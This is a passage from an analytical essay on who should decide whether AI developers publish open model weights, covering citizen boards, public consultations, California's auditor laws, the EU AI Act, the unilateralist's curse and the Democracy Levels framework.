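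A golden share, which is a nominal share that can outvote all the others, would go much further. A perpetual purpose trust, which exists to serve a purpose and has no individual beneficiaries, would hold it. The committee governing the trust would be either a representative sample of the public, chosen by lot, or people elected by the company's stakeholders. It could overrule the investors on anything put to a shareholder vote.

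Companies seldom ask shareholders to approve a product, however, so the golden share would not by itself give the committee control over releases. The company's rules would have to require a shareholder vote before it published a model's weights. Otherwise the committee could act only indirectly, for example by replacing the directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has this kind of indirect power, but the public does not choose its trustees.

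An oversight board could deal with releases more directly. Its members could be ordinary people chosen by lot. In another version, which Seger and colleagues call perhaps more palatable, a group chosen by lot would elect the board from nominees put forward by officials such as state governors. Two or three members might also promise to follow the result of a public poll or a citizens' assembly when they vote. This would guarantee the public's view some weight but would seldom decide the matter, since three such members on a board of nine would still need two more votes for a majority. Seger and colleagues leave open which decisions would go to the board and whether the company would have to obey it. No frontier developer is known to have created a board or golden share of this kind.

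All of these arrangements require the company's consent. Seger and colleagues also discuss having governments instead require developers to obtain authorisation before releasing large models. They point out that only regulation can enforce a rule before publication. Liability may deter a careless release, but a court can apply it only after the harm. An authorising agency would be democratic in the usual sense that an elected government would be accountable for it, even if no ordinary citizen took part in a given case. Seger and colleagues also want developers, open-source communities, academics and civil society to deliberate on the rules, partly to keep the AI industry from capturing the regulator. They warn that companies may use safety concerns as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage. This is a real danger with open weights, because a developer that sells access to a closed model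 benefits when a rival cannot give a similar one away.

Seger and colleagues propose a narrower body for models that stay closed. A committee representing different interests would decide which outside researchers may study a model and how much access they get. Without this committee, a developer might favour researchers whose work suits its market interests, or steer their work by limiting what they can examine. They suggested the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce for the role. It later became AISI, which has no power to approve or forbid a release.

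### Letting the public set the tests

*A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024), published by the American non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, calls for public input at an earlier stage, in the evaluations that determine whether a system "gets released at all". People outside the company could help choose what the tests measure and help write the company's safety framework. They could also set "red lines" for release.

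For open weights, one red line might be that a model must not give novices meaningful help with a known pathogen, even after hostile fine-tuning. The developer's staff would test each new model against this line, so an assembly would not have to meet for every release, which could save months. But staff would still have to decide whether a model's scores crossed the line. A public red line would need public thresholds, or at least an outside examiner who knew them, to avoid a dispute like the one over OpenAI's unpublished biology thresholds.

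The Collective Intelligence Project also suggests a permanent stakeholder council inside each AI company. Members would be chosen through some combination of broad sampling, self-selection and expertise. The precedents are Meta's Oversight Board and a permanent citizens' council in Belgium. The project does not specify which releases would go to the council or what would happen if management disagreed with it. Under a further proposal, "evaluation juries" would decide on a proportionate response to high-profile incidents. A jury could ask a company to withdraw a closed model, but if the weights had been published, it would have fewer remedies, such as a warning, a corrected version or a limit on the next release.

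The project has worked with OpenAI on a public ranking of AI risks and with Anthropic on a set of principles that about 1,000 Americans helped to write for Claude. Both exercises show that a frontier developer will sometimes ask the public for input, but in each case the developer kept the decision on whether to release its models.

### A worldwide consultation

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, wants the public to answer the broader question of what AI is for. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, she proposes a global consultation in three tiers. She would prefer in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible but fears there may not be time, so the fastest tier comes first.

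| Tier | Who would organise it | How people would take part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI companies, through their chatbots | Hundreds of millions of users or more answer questions about what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it | An interim draft within months, with differences between regions |
| 2 | Technology companies; Landemore points to Meta's earlier forums | People around the world talk to one another online, with AI facilitators | A richer text that can replace parts of the draft |
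| 3 | Governments, with the United Nations for the final global assembly | Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible | A text that can ratify, amend or replace the earlier ones |

Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the final text would not be enforceable in court, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and those who ignored it would damage their reputations. Landemore also suggests that states or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and preferential supplies of chips. These penalties would add to the pressure on reputation, but governments and companies would first have to agree to impose them.

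A text of this kind could affect open releases without deciding any of them. It might include a principle that nobody should publish a model able to help design a new pathogen, and campaigners could cite that principle against a release. But somebody else would have to judge whether the principle applied to a particular model. The plan has no procedure for putting a new model before the public.

Landemore acknowledges that the users of AI services may not represent humanity, and that the AI systems that summarise their answers are not neutral. She cites *The Economist*'s comparison of 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries, in which the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. She proposes having several models debate the draft and then letting people correct it in the slower tiers. If the first tier asked about open weights, OpenAI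 and Google would have an interest in how their chatbots phrased the question, because they keep their strongest models closed and compete with developers that publish theirs. The tier would also miss people who use only open-weight models on their own machines.

The consultation remains a proposal, but the technology for its first tier exists. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. It asked how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, but did not ask them to write rules for AI developers.

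### Norms and licences among researchers

In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, published before ChatGPT came out, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) called for a review board for foundation models, the large general models that people adapt to many tasks. The board would develop community norms and encourage developers to coordinate on release. By "release" they meant giving outside researchers access to data, code and models, which a developer can do without letting the public download the weights.

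A board with this task could still influence open releases. If respected researchers agreed on what a developer should test and disclose before sharing a model, a company that ignored them would have to explain itself. But norms work mainly on developers who care about other researchers' opinions, and the people who set the norms would answer to a professional community rather than the public. In early 2023, there was still no standards body for model release, and no one regularly convened discussions of it.

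Later that year, Seger and colleagues again called for shared standards on which parts of a model are safe to release, and in which combinations. They wanted developers, standards organisations and open-source communities to define these standards, with open-source communities playing a central part. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, was one candidate for contributing industry expertise, although its members had generally not published the weights of their most advanced models.

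BigScience, an international collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers that Hugging Face coordinated, made the release decision for its own model. In July 2022 it published the weights of BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters. Members of the collaboration also wrote a licence that let anyone download and modify BLOOM but prohibited certain uses, such as giving medical advice or predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who shared the model or a modified version had to apply the same restrictions.

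The group that took part in releasing BLOOM was much larger and more international than a company's leadership. But most participants were researchers who had volunteered for a project to build an open model, so they were unlikely to decide against publishing it. The French state supplied computing time on a public supercomputer, but the French public had no vote on the release, and no outside body could veto it. Like other open-weight licences, BLOOM's was hard to enforce.

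### California's private assessors

Unlike the other proposed assessors, California's have a basis in law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and a companion bill, AB 1405, became law the same day. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for recognising "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. A non-profit, a university or a company could qualify.

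The recognised organisations will have no say over release. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require anyone to hire one or undergo an audit "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" an AI model. So a developer can publish its weights without an assessment, or after a bad one. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the system a "voluntary flexible framework".

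If someone sues over harm from an AI model after its release, evidence that the model was audited under a recognised standard is relevant but does not settle the case. This gives a cautious developer some reason to seek an audit. The developer may pay the auditor at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. That rule prevents the most obvious way to buy a favourable result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again may still hesitate to disappoint a client.

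An earlier version of the bill would have given private bodies a larger role. The legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which the state's attorney general would have designated for three years at a time. They could have certified AI models as safe and decertified those that no longer met their requirements. If a model was certified when it caused an injury, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person rebutted that presumption.

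Even then, a certified developer would have gained protection in court, and the summary of that version contains no ban on releasing uncertified models. Certification would also have suited open weights poorly, because the developer could not recall copies of the model if an assessor withdrew its certificate. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later draft, names Fathom, a non-profit that advocates independent verification of AI, as the bill's source. That draft no longer included the certificates, and neither does the enacted law.

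AB 1405 regulates auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of whether a developer's internal controls comply with state law. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or accept an audit if a financial or business interest would compromise their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove offenders from the registry. The summary does not mention any power for auditors to delay or stop a release.

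The two laws could affect a release indirectly through a third. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer's framework ruled out publishing the weights of any model above a certain threshold and the developer published one anyway, an audit might reveal the breach and help the state act on it. This is an inference from how the laws fit together. The check would also be limited, because the developer would have written the threshold itself and the audit might come only after publication.

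Ordinary citizens have little part in this system. The agency must convene working groups on standards that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It may also consult consumer, labour and civil society groups. SB 813 does not call for a panel chosen by lot or a public vote on what level of risk is acceptable. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for recognising an assessor.

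## Whether the decision should leave the developer

A developer pays for a model's training, usually knows the model better than anyone outside, and is generally free to publish it. A release body would limit that freedom, so its supporters have to explain what is wrong with leaving the choice to the developer. Their two main arguments concern the people whom a release affects and what happens when several developers each decide alone.

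### Who bears the consequences

Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for handing a decision about AI to a democratic process when three conditions hold: the decision has harms or benefits that fall on third parties rather than the decision-maker, the people affected cannot easily or reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. They do not want every decision about AI to be democratic.

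The first condition clearly holds for a frontier model that could help someone attack a hospital's network or build a biological weapon. The victims would include people who had never used the model, and the developer would bear little of the harm, especially if nobody could trace the attack to its weights. The condition also holds for benefits. When a clinic runs a free model on its own computers, most of the gain goes to the clinic and its patients. A developer that considers only its own interests may therefore publish a dangerous model or withhold a useful one, so this condition supports giving outsiders a say but does not favour restriction. People dispute the size of the effect. If an equally capable model is already available for download, another one adds little harm for third parties, and probably little benefit.

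People who dislike a model can decline to use it, but they cannot opt out of an epidemic or a cyberattack that it made easier. The second condition plainly holds for such harms, but it is harder to apply to slower effects on work or public life. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue in *Beyond Participatory AI* that people in modern digital societies can no longer opt out of AI at all, because medicine, finance and the courts have come to rely on it. That may be true, but it applies equally to closed models, so it supports a public say over AI in general more than over the publication of weights. Open weights differ here only in that their release is permanent.

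The third condition holds for far fewer releases. Ovadya and colleagues describe a hypothetical British assembly on AI persuasion in which 100 people deliberate for 60 hours each, or 6,000 hours in total, not counting the work of staff and experts or any delay. That effort would be well justified if it avoided an epidemic, but absurd for a translation model that adds nothing to what people can already download. Models such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI judged might add a little biological capability, fall somewhere in between. Somebody has to estimate the danger before anyone can know whether a full process is worthwhile, and at present that is usually the developer. Deciding the general rule democratically would take less time and money than holding a full process for each release. One example from Ovadya and colleagues is choosing the safety thresholds that increasingly capable models must meet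 before release.

### The unilateralist's curse

These conditions could justify a public say even if there were only one developer. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, identify a further problem when there are several. Suppose that several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement of what is best for everyone. Even if the step is a mistake, one person who overestimates its value can take it, so the most optimistic person in effect decides for the rest.

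Their clearest example is the rabbit in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two from England in 1859, reportedly thinking that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions. As Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, whoever wins an auction may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

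#### The arithmetic

If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly publishing a harmful model, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With five developers and a 10% chance of error for each, the chance that all five avoid the mistake is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one makes it is 41%.

Suppose three of the five accept one common decision, and whoever makes it also has a 10% error rate. That leaves three independent decisions, so the chance of a wrong release falls to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If all five accept the common decision, it is 10%. The last column of the table applies the same 10% to the opposite error, withholding a model that would have done more good than harm.

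| Arrangement | Independent decisions | Chance that someone publishes a harmful model | Chance that nobody publishes a useful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers decide alone | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three share a decision and two decide alone | 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| All five share a decision | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The 10% is an illustration, since nobody has measured how often developers misjudge a release. Bostrom and colleagues instead derive the error rate from a model in which each person's estimate is the true value of the step plus random noise. If the true value is one standard deviation of the noise below zero, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the step worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one takes it is about half.

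The most doubtful assumption is that the developers' errors are independent. Developers read the same research, use some of the same tests and watch one another's releases. If all five would make the same mistake, five decisions are no riskier than one, and a common body would not reduce the risk. If their errors are partly shared, the true risk would usually fall between 10% and 41%. The calculation also assumes that all five could publish much the same model, and that the common decision is as reliable as a single developer's. A somewhat less reliable body could still help, because the three decisions it replaces carry a combined risk of 27%, and it lowers the total as long as its own error rate is below that.

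Nobody in the original model acts from self-interest. Real developers have commercial reasons to publish or withhold, which may change their error rates, but the curse would remain even if those reasons disappeared.

#### The opposite error

When five developers decide separately, a useful model stays unpublished only if all five wrongly withhold it, which happens in one case in 100,000. When they make one joint decision, a useful model stays unpublished in one case in ten. A joint decision therefore makes wrongful release rarer but wrongful withholding much more common.

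Which error matters more depends on how many models are harmful and how bad they are. If one model in ten would do more harm than good, the common decision does better only when a harmful release does at least about three times as much damage as a useful one does good. If only one in a hundred is harmful, the damage has to be about 32 times as large. The damage from a model that could help start an epidemic might well exceed both figures, but the damage from one whose main danger is more convincing spam probably would not. This comparison somewhat understates the case for the common decision, because a body that wrongly withholds a model can approve it later, so the public loses some months of use rather than the whole benefit.

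Adding vetoes can also block useful releases. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any one party can block an action, the most pessimistic party decides, as can happen when a permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. If a useful model needed approval from five bodies, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one would block it would be 41%.

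#### Why a common decision need not be democratic

The arithmetic favours one decision over several, whoever makes it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that letting the tallest person decide would remove much of the loss. A government agency or a committee of the developers could do the same for open weights.

Developers could correct for the curse on their own by becoming more cautious as the number of rivals grows. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if they estimate the action's value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations of noise above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this would work well in practice, since people calculate imperfectly and seldom have a single number for the value of a real action.

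The reasons for a wider vote are partly moral. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three parties that could take an action. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. A vote among the three would approve the action, which seems wrong. Such a vote may also be skewed, because it excludes anyone who could have developed the same ability but judged it too dangerous. A committee of frontier developers would have this fault, since it would exclude any company or university that had decided against training such models.

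#### The historical objection

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had always deferred to the group. Mavericks and dissidents brought about much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that disputes their conclusion, emphasizes this concession. One such dissident was Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably opposed it.

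Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards lone action did some good. These points do not settle whether lone action has helped on balance. Ellsberg's leak is also a poor comparison for open weights, because readers could not use the Pentagon Papers to attack strangers. A closer comparison is an article in *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it to protest against nuclear secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake.

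### Developers outside the agreement

The same calculation supports the strongest practical objection to a release body, which is that some developers may refuse to join. If the body binds three developers out of five, the risk of a wrong release is still 27%, and it would be 19% even if the body never made a mistake. The developers who refuse may also be the less careful ones. If each of those two has a 30% chance of a wrong release, the overall risk is 64% without the body and 56% with it.

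Many of the leading publishers of open weights are Chinese, so a body that bound only American companies would not cover the developers most likely to publish first. National laws do not fully solve this, because the unilateralist's curse can reappear between countries. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the country with the most favorable view of a step is the most likely to allow it.

Supporters can answer that cutting the risk from 41% to 27% removes a third of it, which is worthwhile even though some risk remains. This is a good answer if the developers the body does not bind might decide against publishing. If one of them is certain to publish a comparable model, the chance of a wrong release is 100% with or without the body.

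Delay can still help somewhat in that case. If a developer holds back the weights of its strongest model for a few months, software companies can use the controlled version to find and fix faults before attackers have a copy that nobody can monitor. But this works only when that developer is ahead of the others. Withholding an American model that trails a Chinese open-weight model would gain defenders almost no time.

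A release body could also approve a model once rivals have made comparable weights public. Developers would then give up less by joining, because they would seldom have to withhold something that everyone could get elsewhere. But the least careful developer would set the standard for the rest, which is the weakness of judging releases by marginal risk that the gpt-oss case showed.

Researchers have sometimes agreed to hold back their own work. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. This is encouraging, but the pause lasted less than a year and involved researchers in one field. AI companies have investors and paying customers,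 and some of their governments regard one another as rivals.

A party may also want a vote but refuse to accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries deciding on a project to alter the climate. Four promise to follow a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. Excluding the fifth seems fair and gives it some reason to make the same promise. A body that decides on model releases could likewise refuse a vote to developers that will not promise to follow its decisions, although a company determined to publish would lose little by being left out.

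### Choices by users and shareholders

Ovadya and colleagues mostly agree with the view that individuals should decide for themselves which AI they use. They make exceptions for decisions that affect society as a whole or seriously harm others, and for cases where people's immediate choices differ from what they would want on reflection. They add that users often have little real choice because switching between AI systems is difficult. Open weights reduce this problem by letting users keep and adapt their own copies, which gives them more control than a closed service does.

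A defender of free choice could argue that the law should punish people who misuse a model and leave everyone else alone. Most countries treat kitchen knives this way, and it is probably the right approach for most open models. It works less well when a single offender could kill a great many people, or when investigators are unlikely to find the offender. The traditional argument for individual liberty also makes an exception for harm to others, so its supporters need not oppose every limit on publication. But they have good reason to demand evidence that a particular model is dangerous enough to justify limiting its release.

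Shareholders have a different kind of claim, because they paid for the model. One view, most associated with the economist Milton Friedman, is that a company serves society best by maximising its profits. Ovadya and colleagues reply that this can be true only if the company bears the costs it imposes on others, which usually requires government action. They also argue that sharing some decisions would harm a company less than forced regulation, a court-ordered break-up or the loss of public trust. That is plausible for a company under heavy political pressure, but they give no figures, and a company that expects no regulation has less reason to believe it.

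Profit can push a company toward open weights or away from them, as Nvidia's open models and Meta's closed flagship show. Shareholders in either company might be satisfied with a decision that was bad for the public. They probably have the strongest claim against a body that could force publication, since publication would give away an asset they had paid for. A body that could only stop or delay a release would interfere less with their property, because the company could still sell access to the model.

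### Expertise and speed

In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) argues for combining expert and public judgement, but first sets out the case for leaving such decisions to experts. Scientific findings depend on evidence, not majority opinion, and specialists understand the evidence better. Public debate about AI also suffers from exaggerated fears and hopes. Ter-Minassian's example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiological expertise took precedence over public opinion in decisions to impose lockdowns.

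The pandemic is a weaker example than it first appears. Epidemiologists could estimate how far closing schools would slow the virus, but they could not work out from their training how much lost education was acceptable in return. Ovadya and colleagues accept that non-experts should not make technical decisions about AI, but argue that many of the decisions depend heavily on values. They add that citizens' assemblies have handled comparably complex subjects with teaching from experts. This argument is limited, however, because people who misunderstand the size of a risk will also weigh it badly.

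A more serious difficulty is that democratic processes can take months. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate, which brought together 150 people chosen by lot in 2019, held seven sessions over several months. In Brazil, a commission spent more than 240 days drafting an AI law. Open-weight models follow the frontier so closely that a competitor could publish an equivalent model before a process this long had finished.

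Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes need not be slow if people invest in better ones. Developers already take a long time over some releases, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Meta did with Muse Spark Open. A public process that ran alongside the technical tests might add only a few weeks. But it could not finish before the tests did, and a late test result might force its members to reconsider.

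Critics also worry that democracies will fall behind countries without such processes. Ovadya and colleagues answer that using democratic methods demonstrates the values democracies want to defend, and that better decisions may speed up innovation. The first point does not address the worry, which is about relative strength. A better answer is that delaying publication of the weights does not delay the training of the next model, and the developer can sell access in the meantime. Delay is more likely to reduce influence over the researchers and businesses that build on open models, since they may choose Chinese models while an American one waits for a decision.

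### What governments can already do

Perhaps elected governments should decide, and companies should stay out of democratic experiments. A commentary by Democracy Technologies, a site that covers digital participation, calls it an obvious conflict of interest for a company to commission and fund a process on the rules for its own industry. Few people would trust an oil company to do so. Even if the company did not interfere with the discussion, somebody would have to choose the questions, and the commentary notes that those OpenAI suggested in 2023 largely avoided the subjects it was most criticized for, such as copyright and transparency. The commentary describes company experiments as more credible when they concern internal matters.

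The release of a single model is only partly an internal matter, since the company owns the weights but the public bears some of the risk. Ovadya and colleagues agree that government action is crucial but think it is not enough, because companies are closer to the relevant information and can act faster than lawmakers, governments can be undemocratic themselves, and the risks cross borders. These points are true, but a company can usually abandon its own process when the result becomes inconvenient, which it cannot do with a law.

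#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a public authority power over release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to foreign developers that place a model on the EU market, and under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository counts as doing so.

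The Act exempts developers of open-weight models from preparing some of the technical documentation if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. A licence that restricts commercial use, like the one for the largest Qwen 3.8-Max model, would probably not qualify for the exemption.

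The exemption from documentation does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold most frontier models are likely to exceed. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they intend to publish the weights.

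This power is real but poorly suited to open weights. The Act does not require a developer to get permission before publishing. If the Commission acts afterwards, it can make the developer and perhaps European websites stop offering the model, but it cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded. The power would help most if the Commission saw worrying test results and acted before the upload. Citizens have no formal part in that decision, although the Commission answers to the elected European Parliament.

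#### The United States

American federal policy leaves the choice with the developer. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes the decision as "fundamentally up to the developer" and promises a supportive environment for open models. Even the stricter export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 covered the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule four months later.

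No federal agency is known to have a specific power to approve or refuse the publication of a model's weights. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press reported as an agreement to "self-police". California's new system of private auditors, SB 813, is also voluntary. In July, the White House signalled possible bans on Chinese models. These would restrict who could use a model in the United States, but they would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing it.

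So in the EU, the advice to leave the matter to government means relying on an authority that can act but may act too late. In the United States, unless Congress passes a new law, it mostly means leaving the decision with the developer.

### Deliberation and conflicts of power

A panel of citizens might reach a thoughtful decision and still lack the power to make it last. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell presents an objection he developed with his colleague Hahrie Han. In their view, democracy is mainly a struggle between groups over power and resources, and its achievement is to keep that struggle peaceful and produce some fair results. Many people in AI prefer a version based on polite discussion among a random sample of the public, which Farrell thinks leaves out most of politics.

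The first of his two complaints is that AI companies consult the public on troublesome questions they would rather not answer themselves, but not on those central to their profits, such as who decides on the release of new versions. A body with real power over open weights would address this complaint directly, but a purely advisory one would be open to it.

The second complaint would apply even if the body's decisions were binding. Farrell draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who distinguished resembling a group of people from acting on their behalf. A random sample can show what the public might think if it had time to study a question. But the public has not authorised the members to decide, and it cannot hold them to account. The group may have dissolved by the time angry citizens hear of the decision.

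The French climate convention shows that a panel may have little protection against a government that weakens its proposals. Its members produced 149 proposals, and President Macron had promised to pass them on "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulation. Ter-Minassian recounts that most did not take effect in their original form and that the government's 2021 law weakened several important ones. The members had no party or voters of their own to force the government to keep its promise. This fits Farrell's account, though it does not prove that an organised movement would have done better.

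Ovadya and colleagues accept that democracy involves more than collective decisions. They reply that their approach is compatible with different theories of democracy, including those that emphasise conflict, because every theory needs some procedure for deciding. This is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem of accountability. The dispute over open weights already has organised sides, including companies that sell closed access, companies that publish weights and companies that sell the chips. The losers would not accept a panel's verdict simply because its members had listened to one another, and would turn to the courts, the press and the legislature. A panel would be in a stronger position if elected representatives had created it by law and could change its rules, since voters could then hold those representatives accountable for it.

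### Whether participation is the right aim

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that this demand has weak grounds, and that meeting it would duplicate existing governance and use resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also thinks that broad participation creates its own moral blind spots and is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it.

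As Maas and Moreno Inglés explain Himmelreich's first point, participation needs a justification because it is expensive and slow and may produce worse judgements. The justification could be coercive power, effects that pervade people's lives, or a system of cooperation in which people are already involved. Himmelreich thinks that AI supplies none of these by itself. A court that uses an AI system, for instance, was already coercive before it used one. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI is coercive in a broader sense, because people cannot avoid it, and that nobody can neatly separate a technology's effects from those of the society that uses it.

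Their broader sense of coercion is hard to apply to open weights, since publishing a file does not force anyone to do anything. But outsiders may be entitled to a say even when no one coerces them. Many countries give a chemical plant's neighbours a hearing before it opens because an accident could kill them, though the plant does not coerce them. The case for giving outsiders a say over dangerous releases rests on a similar imposed risk, which is close to the first two conditions that Ovadya and colleagues set out.

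Himmelreich's objection about cost is stronger. It counts heavily against consulting the public on every model, but much less against consulting them on the few that approach a serious danger threshold. How much a release body would duplicate existing governance depends on the country; in the United States, it would duplicate little. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with Himmelreich that not everybody should take part, and they prefer representative groups. But they add that real control would include the power to refuse a system altogether, an option that organisers of public participation often leave out.

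In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) think that eight common arguments against democratising AI are misconceptions, but accept that it may have real drawbacks. Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive institutions that make and carry out public decisions, rather than reject democratic control. For open weights, that would probably mean a regulator that hears the people affected, publishes its reasons and answers to an elected government. Such a regulator would have the legal authority and continuity that a temporary assembly lacks. It could also ask an assembly to judge the trade-off in the hardest cases, if the law allowed time for this before the developer published the weights.

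## Setting the body's powers and making them binding

An assembly's decision on a hard case may be advisory or binding. Even if a developer promises to follow the decision, it may be free to withdraw that promise later. The designers of a release body therefore have to decide how much decision-making power the developer should hand over, and how to stop the developer from taking it back.

### The Democracy Levels

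*Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) offers a vocabulary for the first of these choices. It starts from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or regulator that decides alone, and divides decision-making into five roles: informing the decision, specifying the options, making the decision, starting the process, and metagovernance (setting the rules of the process itself). The democracy level rises as a democratic process takes over more of these roles.

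The framework's designers illustrate it with rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people. The last column of the table applies the framework to open-weight release and does not come from them.

| Level | Definition in the framework | Application to open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authority holds all formal power | The developer decides alone whether to publish |
| L1 | A democratic process informs the authority, which chooses when to consult and what to ask | A panel advises for or against publication when the developer asks it to |
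| L2 | The process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | The panel's ruling stands unless, for example, the developer's board rejects it within 14 days and publishes its reasons |
| L3 | The decision binds the authority, provided it is feasible and within the remit | The developer must follow the ruling, but still chooses which models to submit |
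| L4 | The authority commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a stated condition occurs | A test result above a published threshold starts a binding case automatically, and the weights stay private until it ends |
| L5 | The authority hands the whole domain to a system of checks and balances, which also governs when and how to use democratic processes | The public body also sets the threshold, the panel's procedure and the rules for changing both |

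By this measure, the release of gpt-oss was at L0. OpenAI took advice on testing from outside experts, but no democratic process informed the decision to publish. Altman's poll on X was at most a weak L1, since it concerned only which model to build.

Ovadya and colleagues mention in passing that a company might put release decisions at L2 and the rules for a model's behaviour at L4. L2 lets the developer veto the panel's decisions, which is a particular problem for open weights. A developer that vetoes a vote to publish can still release the weights later, but one that vetoes a vote to withhold and publishes them can't take them back. A sensible L2 agreement would make it much harder to veto a vote to withhold, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote of the company's directors and a waiting period before the upload.

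For open weights, the move from L3 to L4 probably matters most in practice, but the automatic trigger helps only if the developer can't control it. A developer that runs its own tests and keeps its thresholds private, as OpenAI did with its biology thresholds for gpt-oss, could repeatedly judge its new models to be just below the threshold. A cruder trigger, such as the amount of computing used in training, would be harder to manipulate but would also send more harmless models to the panel.

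L5 may not be the best level for this purpose, because a body that sets its own threshold could gradually extend its authority to models that pose little danger. Ovadya and colleagues suggest checks and balances such as "multi-body sortition", in which several groups chosen by lot hold different powers. That is an elaborate arrangement for a body that may hear only a few cases a year. But someone has to control the rules, and if the developer does, it can abolish the process.

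A level also doesn't measure a decision's scope. A company could give a panel L4 power over one small model and keep every other release at L0. Ovadya and colleagues note that the remit can also limit how long a decision binds, for example to two years or until a model passes a particular benchmark. For open weights, an expiry date makes sense only for a refusal, since publication is permanent.

A high level does not guarantee a good process either. Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately, and warn that giving a poor process too much power can produce a backlash. They also distinguish a company's commitment to obey from its ability to bind itself. For example, a chief executive can make a sincere public promise that no court would enforce. A company may also decline to bind itself even when it has excellent legal means of doing so.

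### Choosing a level for a particular release

The same framework includes a Levels Decision Tool, a list of questions about the decision and the organisation that currently makes it. A "yes" may be a reason for a higher level, a lower one, or either, depending on the circumstances. The tool has no scoring system, so users must decide how much each answer counts.

A hypothetical American developer wants to publish the weights of a frontier model. After malicious fine-tuning, the model exploits software flaws somewhat better than any existing open-weight model. Experts disagree about how much this would help real attackers, and the developer's staff disagree about whether to publish. A Chinese competitor will probably publish a comparable model within five months. The table applies some of the tool's questions to this case.

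| Question | Answer for the sample release | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision have large effects on outsiders? | Yes. An attack could harm hospitals that never used the model | Higher |
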